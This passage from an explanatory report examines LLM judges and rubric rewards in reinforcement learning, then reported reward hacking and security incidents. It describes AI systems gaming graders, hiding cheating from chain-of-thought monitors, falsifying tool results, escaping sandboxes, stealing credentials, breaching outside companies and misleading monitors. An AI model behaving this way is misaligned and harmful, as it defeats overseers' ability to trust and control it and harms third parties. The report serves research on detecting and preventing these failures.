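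Much of the gain came from the reference answer. Showing it to the judge without any rubric added 7.8 points. Grading with a rubric written without the reference answer scored only 0.3 points higher than showing the judge the answer alone, though Gunjal and colleagues call the difference significant. To use a reference answer in grading a business report, someone would first have to write one.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also judged whether the HealthBench answers met criteria written by physicians. An answer style that earned undeserved rewards in training would therefore probably earn undeserved marks in the test too. On the multiple-choice test GPQA-Diamond, the rubric method's relative gain over a plain rating was at most 7 per cent. That result is harder to inflate, but it doesn't measure the quality of open-ended writing.

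Later work used stronger judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judges for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions. With GPT-4o-mini, the HealthBench score peaked at 29.3 per cent after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score was still rising when training ended, at 31.6 per cent.

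Developers can also use different graders for different tasks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study that used exact checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. Combining the two did better than using either kind of reward alone.

Judges that give whole-number ratings often rate two attempts the same, so GRPO can't learn which is better. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. If a judge gives 7 a probability of 60 per cent and 8 a probability of 40 per cent, the score is 7.4. With 20 rating levels, this raised the share of pairs of command-line attempts that the judge ranked correctly from 73.1 to 77.5 per cent. In training on mathematics, it made GRPO about 1.1 times as sample-efficient. But finer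 scores can also mislead GRPO, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores in a group. If they all lie between 7.38 and 7.42, the division turns meaningless differences into advantages as large as those from real differences in quality.

### A judge that can see what changed

When an agent works in an application, code can supply facts that a judge would otherwise have to take from the agent's own account. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three graders on the same kind of tool-use task in Agent World Model (AWM), a collection of artificial applications. The first grader was GPT-5, which read only the record of the attempt. The second was a program that compared the database before and after the attempt and decided alone. The third was GPT-5 with both the record and the program's findings.

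The table gives success rates as percentages on three outside benchmarks, which use their own scoring and not the training judge.

| Benchmark | Model size (billion weights) | Untrained | Judge only | Code only | Code and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 (tool calls) | 4 | 54.9 | 51.9 | 55.7 | 64.5 |
| | 8 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| | 14 | 61.3 | 65.4 | 65.0 | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 4 | 15.8 | 15.7 | 14.9 | 22.6 |
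| | 8 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| | 14 | 36.7 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe (real tools) | 4 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| | 8 | 6.7 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| | 14 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 12.3 |

The combined grader gave the best result in every comparison except for one tie. On τ²-bench, the largest model got worse with code alone or the judge alone and improved only with both. Wang, Xu and colleagues write that code alone did better than the judge alone, but it did so in only three of these nine comparisons. The differences on MCP-Universe are small, since one task there is worth about half a point.

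Two of their examples show how combining a program with a judge can help. In one, a tool-calling error misled an agent into creating a duplicate event and adding a session to the wrong copy. Those later calls succeeded, so the record alone could have fooled a judge, but the program found that the real event was unchanged. In the other, the program found no change in the database and would have failed the attempt, but the record showed that the task had succeeded. Some of the combined grader's advantage may come from partial credit, since it could award 0.1 for partial completion and the code-only grader couldn't.

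Wang, Xu and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge in training. To measure consistency, they had three other models each judge 100 attempts five times. GPT-5.1 gave the same verdict all five times on 90.8 per cent of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 82.0 per cent and Qwen3.5 on 76.3 per cent. The paper also mentions high agreement between models, but its agreement figures compare repeated verdicts by the same judge, so they don't show how often two judges agree or how often either is right.

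The judging was cheap, at about $1.80 per training step of up to 1,024 attempts. But these tasks leave evidence in a database that a grader can check, and much of a report's quality can't be checked that way.

### How often judges are wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had several judges apply rubrics to answers from an untrained Qwen model, then compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A wrong pass is when a judge marks a criterion as met but the majority marks it as unmet, and a wrong fail is the reverse.

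| Judge | Medical: wrong passes | Medical: wrong fails | Science: wrong passes | Science: wrong fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

These are shares of all verdicts, so the rate of wrong passes among criteria that an answer fails must be higher. All four judges erred more often by accepting than by rejecting, while most rule-based mathematics checkers err more often by rejecting. The panel isn't perfect either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes.

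These rates come from answers by a model that hadn't trained against the judge. Every 25 steps during training, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science. With GPT-OSS-120B it showed no upward trend, staying between 15 and 21 per cent on medical questions and between 19 and 28 per cent on science.

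Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They passed answers that met only part of a criterion, read claims into answers that did not make them, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. Accepting Report B's profit figure would be a mistake of the last kind.

### Models that learned to fool the judge

The clearest failures of model judges come from mathematics and other questions with reference answers, where researchers can tell when the judge is wrong. Huang, Zeng and colleagues compared rule-based checkers with judges in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, which Gupta and Joshi review. The rules rejected many correct answers, which limited how much the trained model improved. When the judge was a model fine-tuned for checking answers, the trained model learned to exploit it, and near step 450 the training reward and the true success rate began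 to diverge. In up to 77.9 per cent of cases, simple patterns fooled judges that write out their reasoning, while judges that only classify an answer resisted them. Running the rules first and then a model on the answers they rejected added 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7 per cent.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a cruder failure when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the reference answer and the model's response. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Most were just an opening such as "Solution", yet the judge kept marking them correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, about 94 per cent of the outputs became "Thought Process:".

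Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten such near-empty responses to a range of judges, and found that larger judges weren't reliably better at rejecting them. On one collection of general questions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked "Thought process:" as correct 67.0 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 28.9 per cent, OpenAI's o1 3.4 per cent and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.5 per cent. On some other questions, GPT-4o marked a lone colon as correct up to 35 per cent of the time.

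To build a judge that resists these near-empty responses, they took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it incorrect. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned two Qwen models, Master-RM-7B and Master-RM-32B. Master-RM-7B accepted almost none of the near-empty responses and still agreed closely with human verdicts on normal answers. Master-RM-32B accepted up to about 5 per cent of the near-empty responses on one collection. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested these judges as graders in a training run.

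Gupta and Joshi report that Li, Wu and Liu tested a hardened judge in training. With an ordinary judge, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Fine-tuning the judge on the tokens that had fooled it prevented every such collapse across two datasets. The hardened judges were less reliable against new tokens, since a fresh search found some that fooled them between 9 and 31 per cent of the time.

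In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known bias in the judge for open-ended answers. The judge added 0.5 to the score for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 steps. It usually learned sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, much as conditional advantage predicted in the arithmetic experiments.

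Training with a biased judge could leave the model worse than it was before training. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training with the ordinary judge raised the score to 47.4, while training with a judge biased towards self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The planted bonus of 0.5 may be larger than most natural biases, so the experiment is better evidence of how exploitation develops than of how common it is.

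### Good marks for worse answers

A model can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger judge, the three panel models compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent without it.

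When graded without the rubric on seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. One likely reason is that 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 8.6 per cent rewarded correctness or leaving something out. Listing what a report should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. Overall quality fell after training with either judge, but about twice as much with the weaker one.

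This is the best evidence here against relying on rubric scores, but each setting had only one training run, and language models also gave the verdicts without a rubric. The trained model's HealthBench score did rise. Physicians might value the added completeness more than the panel did, or, like the panel, they might dislike the longer answers.

### Why developers use judges anyway

The first argument for judges and rubrics is that little work has an exact answer. Developers who train only on what a simple program can check must leave out much paid work, including many of the office tasks for which one environment supplier expects demand to grow. Rubrics are also easier to inspect and change than the reward models used in RLHF, because the builder can see which criterion earned the reward, correct its wording and change the judge without collecting new human rankings. Agent World Model's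 results support using judges and rubrics when code can supply some of the evidence.

The argument against LLM judges is that they are learned models, so a policy can learn to exploit them. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for R1's reasoning tasks for this reason. Using a stronger judge may only hide the problem. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Liu and colleagues in which models trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the separate, stronger judge used to measure true quality. One model won 89.6 per cent of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark with such answers.

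Gains on tool-use benchmarks that have their own scoring are good evidence that a judge can be a useful grader when it sees the application's state. The evidence that judges are useful for grading reports and advice is much weaker, because language models both supplied the rewards and measured the improvement.

### A test with expert readers

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to check whether a model is exploiting the judge used to train it. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the same answers to unfamiliar tasks. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the stronger judge's scores level off, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. The paper acknowledges that the stronger judge isn't ground truth, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that it can fail too.

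Replacing the second judge with experts would address the dispute directly. Researchers could train three copies of one model to write business reports, one with a rubric, one with an overall rating and one by imitating expert reports, using the same amount of computation for each. They would save early and late versions from each run. Experts who knew neither the source of a report nor the rubric would then choose the more useful of two reports on the same question. The late versions matter most, since GPT-4o-mini's medical run looked successful at step 200.

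With 200 independent comparisons, a 60 per cent preference for the trained model would have a margin of error of about 7 points, small enough to distinguish the result from an even split. If experts' preference grew with the judge's scores until the end of training, that would support the use of rubrics for such work. If it levelled off or reversed while the scores kept rising, the critics would be right about that judge and rubric. The experts would need the accounts and time to check them, because someone who only skimmed the two lease reports might choose report B.

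## Incidents of models gaming their graders

In the experiments with biased judges, researchers knew which fault they had planted. Developers have also caught models gaming graders in their own training runs and evaluations, but there someone first had to notice that a high score was undeserved.

### Reading the chain of thought

OpenAI described an early case in its March 2025 paper on monitoring reasoning models. Models in its coding environments learned to pass tests without solving the problems. Their chain of thought often included the plan to do this, so a second language model could catch the cheating by reading the chain of thought. OpenAI then tried penalising rollouts whose reasoning showed an intention to cheat. Some models continued to cheat but learned to leave the intention out of their reasoning.

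A hypothetical group of eight rollouts shows how this can happen. Five attempt the task honestly, fail and get a reward of 0. Three cheat and pass the tests, but two of them mention the cheating in the chain of thought, and the penalty cuts their reward to 0. The third doesn't mention it and gets a reward of 1. Its advantage is +2.65, while the other seven each have an advantage of −0.38, so the update makes unmentioned cheating more likely.

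METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, used simple chain-of-thought monitoring to catalogue reward hacking in its own evaluations. It concluded that the models cheated even though they knew this went against what users wanted.

A model's chain of thought becomes less trustworthy as evidence of gaming if training rewards reasoning that looks innocent, so developers try to keep graders from scoring it. In some training runs for recent OpenAI models, however, LLM judges could read the reasoning of the rollouts they scored. OpenAI's analysis found no clear damage to monitoring. The safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, and added that Anthropic had made the same mistake with several models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

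### Misconduct outside the coding tasks

Rewarding a model for cheating on tests may teach it something more general, which is a larger worry than the nuisance the cheating causes its developer. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They took a pretrained model and trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production runs, which they chose because a model could hack them.

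The model first had to know about the hacks. In one version of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned it on synthetic documents describing them, such as invented articles and blog posts. In the other, they described the hacks in the prompt. As expected, the model then learned to hack during reinforcement learning.

The model also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding checks. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developer's aims. Working as a coding agent, it attempted sabotage, including in the study's own code. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" when a narrow fault spreads into wider misconduct like this.

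Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Three remedies worked better: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to hack, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared.

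Permission helps even though the rewarded actions are the same, perhaps because the model also learns something about itself. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the model generalises from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". If the prompt permits the hack, using it is no longer a bad thing to do.

The set-up differs from ordinary training in two ways. Ordinary training mixes hackable environments with many sound ones, and nobody deliberately teaches the model the hacks beforehand. The second difference may be smaller than it looks, because pretraining data could easily include descriptions of reward hacking.

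### Attempts to repeat the result

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment with open models and programming contest problems, because outsiders can't use Anthropic's environments or Claude's weights. They used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS and about 70,000 synthetic documents. When the prompt described the hacks but asked the models not to use them, all four models still learned to hack in most settings. When only the documents described the hacks, both Olmo models learned to use them, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

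The misconduct was much less consistent than the hacking. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses in the four document-trained runs that learned to hack.

| Run | Open-ended questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| Olmo 7B, second | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
| Olmo 32B, first | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
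| Olmo 32B, second | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

One test accounts for most of the effect, and two runs of the same model differ by as much as 26 points on it. Golechha and colleagues give the first run an overall score of 12.8 per cent. That figure matches the sum of the four results in the table divided by six, which would count two tests they had dropped as zeros. The average of the four results is about 19 per cent.

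Scoring may also explain some of the difference between this study and Anthropic's. The original tests had marked confused or garbled answers from small models as misaligned, so Golechha and colleagues switched to a stricter judge that counts only clear ill intent. Not all the misconduct was due to hacking. In Olmo 32B and the larger GPT-OSS model, the documents alone raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found.

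The replication also showed that a model's reasoning can become misleading even when the reasoning isn't graded. Olmo models trained with a KL penalty hacked about as often as those trained without one, but their reasoning described a genuine attempt at the problem. The penalty may have preserved the starting model's way of reasoning while the reward changed its final output. Golechha and colleagues compared only a few runs, so they don't claim that the penalty caused the difference.

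Telling models that hacking is acceptable has given mixed results. In the replication, models trained with permissive prompts had the highest rates of misconduct on two tests. The results in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) instead match Anthropic's. Misalignment rose as models began to hack, but stayed close to the level of non-hackers if the prompt presented hacking as acceptable. The same study then used synthetic documents to try to implant the belief that hacking is compatible with good conduct. The model stated this belief even in debate and under adversarial prompting, but the belief did not protect it from emergent misalignment. Apparently, a model can state such a belief and still learn the same things from hacking.

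*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide misconduct without removing it, so that it still appears when certain contexts trigger it. This would fit Anthropic's model, which behaved well in chat but badly as an agent.

The clearest evidence that reward hacking need not lead to egregious misalignment comes from Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026). They trained Kimi K2.5 and the larger GPT-OSS model on a varied set of hackable coding environments. Both models learned to hack and kept doing so in environments built quite differently from those in training, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its chain of thought. Neither became egregiously misaligned, which suggests that reward-seeking generalizes more reliably than malice.

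### What Anthropic found in its own environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes reward hacking in production training. The company began building tools to monitor reinforcement learning after Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it did not detect the model's tendency to hack rewards until late in training. In February 2026, it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, after learning to do so in environments that did mention one. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

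By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. It flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix. That figure counts environments rather than rollouts and includes broken tasks and faulty configurations, so it doesn't measure how often models gamed their graders. It may also be too low, because human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automatic monitor's warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

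Anthropic trained a model on 80 hackable environments to study their effect on it. Models had hacked some of these environments in real runs, and reviewers had found the rest to be hackable. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting model Hacker-Opus. In simulated security evaluations, it left its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in these simulations.

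Unlike the model in the 2025 experiment, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when it had no clear grader to satisfy. Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation, research sabotage or interest in reward beyond the current attempt. This makes the model hard to catch, because ordinary tests of good conduct don't reward misbehavior.

The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the training made Hacker-Opus more dangerous. It doesn't separate the effect of rewarded cheating from that of more reinforcement learning in general, which might make any model more persistent. Training another copy for equally long on repaired versions of the 80 environments would help separate the two effects. The experiment also concentrated faults that are spread thinly through a normal training run. Qi and colleagues are right to call reward hacking in training only a plausible risk factor behind the security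 incidents of 2026.

### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented of those incidents happened during an evaluation rather than a training run. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. During the test, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company whose training library was mentioned earlier.

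Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how the agents had behaved. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and in a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought and took no payment from OpenAI.

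One agent decided it had no legitimate way to solve its task and set up a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there, and they soon had a cheat that worked across the benchmark. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly confined to its own sandbox, used the board over the following days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents had concluded from the paper on the benchmark that the automatic scorer would reject an answer if they had clearly cheated to get it. They therefore spent much of their effort trying to defeat a check that the scorer didn't make. They tried to make the cheating look legitimate, to influence the scorer and to alter the record of what they had done. Some deliberately ended their own attempts to give the others information about how the scoring worked.

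OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark, as The Decoder reported. The investigators found that this was one of several motives. The most common reason in the agents' chain of thought was to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool results that an agent had deliberately falsified, though the ones the investigators saw were trials that were easy to notice. According to Greenblatt, the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

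The evaluation can't have taught the agents this behaviour if its scores were not used to update their weights, but earlier training might have. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May, but the investigation covered 7 to 13 July and excluded training. It can therefore show what the agents did and what reasons they gave, but not which environments, if any, had previously rewarded similar conduct.

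### Causes and rates

A related problem arose in Anthropic's own security evaluations, where Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in four incidents. An outside partner's faulty configuration had left the models connected to the internet, although they had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed.

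In these incidents the models were still trying to solve the exercise, not to trick a grader, but like Hacker-Opus they were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. On 30 July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. It withdrew much of that description in a later assessment. Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 attempt from various points with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. The company now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue.

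When Anthropic replayed the incident, the model's claim that nothing was real also misled one of the company's monitors, which reads the chain of thought and raised no alarm. A model can defeat this kind of monitoring without hiding its intentions if it gives a persuasive innocent explanation.

Fortune (2026) reported that both companies have named their training environments as a source of such behaviour. Anthropic, however, could not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning. The habit appeared in some training transcripts but did not become more common as training went on. One would expect it to become more common if the environments had rewarded it directly. Adding environments designed to teach good conduct did reduce it. METR has called for companies to investigate how the motives behind serious incidents arise from training, ideally with independent researchers.

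The incidents are also a poor measure of how often models behave this way. After finding the fourth one, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is not a meaningful rate, because the transcripts covered many kinds of work and most gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Those rates apply to a situation built to provoke the behaviour, and the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that it was simulated.

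The company's pre-release tests had given no warning of misconduct this severe. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a similar experience with a model built for long tasks. Limited use by OpenAI's staff revealed failures that its tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access while it built new tests.

### Pauses in training

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It said in a statement, quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, that it was using the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks over the summer and added a classifier that detects attempts to escape. By the end of August, most of its training had resumed, but some environments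 remained paused pending a manual review or a better classifier.

On 20 September, a model in an OpenAI training run used a configuration error to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company's new monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the July breach and got an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. The September result is more convincing because the engineers who built the monitoring already knew what had happened in July.

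OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the September incident and, during the pause, had teams of agents attack its research systems. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and found ways to communicate when they should have been isolated. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

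The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes by 22 October.

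### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI proposed a more lasting change. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a reasoned argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls this a "north star" and accepts that safety cases for AI models can't yet be as rigorous as those in these industries.

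Much of the proposal concerns environments and graders. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main recommendations:

- Agents and people review the training tasks to remove those that would reward hacking.
- Graders penalise attempts to exploit an environment, but never see the chain of thought.
- Developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which they stop.
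- Storage that nobody can edit keeps the transcripts, so that neither an agent nor a careless engineer can change the record.
- Live monitoring alerts a person on call and can pause a run automatically.

The second recommendation follows from OpenAI's experience in 2025. It lets the grader penalize a model's actions without directly rewarding the model for concealing its intentions. Penalties on actions have some experimental support. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared them with inoculation prompting in two small hackable environments, and the best interventions matched the performance of models trained where hacking was impossible. But a penalty works only on hacking that the grader detects, so training would still reinforce undetected hacking, like the silent cheating in the group of eight.

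A model's reasoning can be misleading even when the grader never sees its chain of thought. Golechha and colleagues' models wrote misleading reasoning that no grader was meant to score for honesty, and the Mythos 5 transcript persuaded a monitor although Anthropic found no training that directly encouraged this. A safety case that relies on monitoring would therefore need separate evidence that the reasoning still shows what the model is doing.

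By November, OpenAI had put part of the proposal into practice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says that it has introduced safety cases, requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and measures how well monitors can detect misconduct from a model's reasoning and actions. It now considers it responsible to train frontier models only if they have no live internet access during training. It was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.
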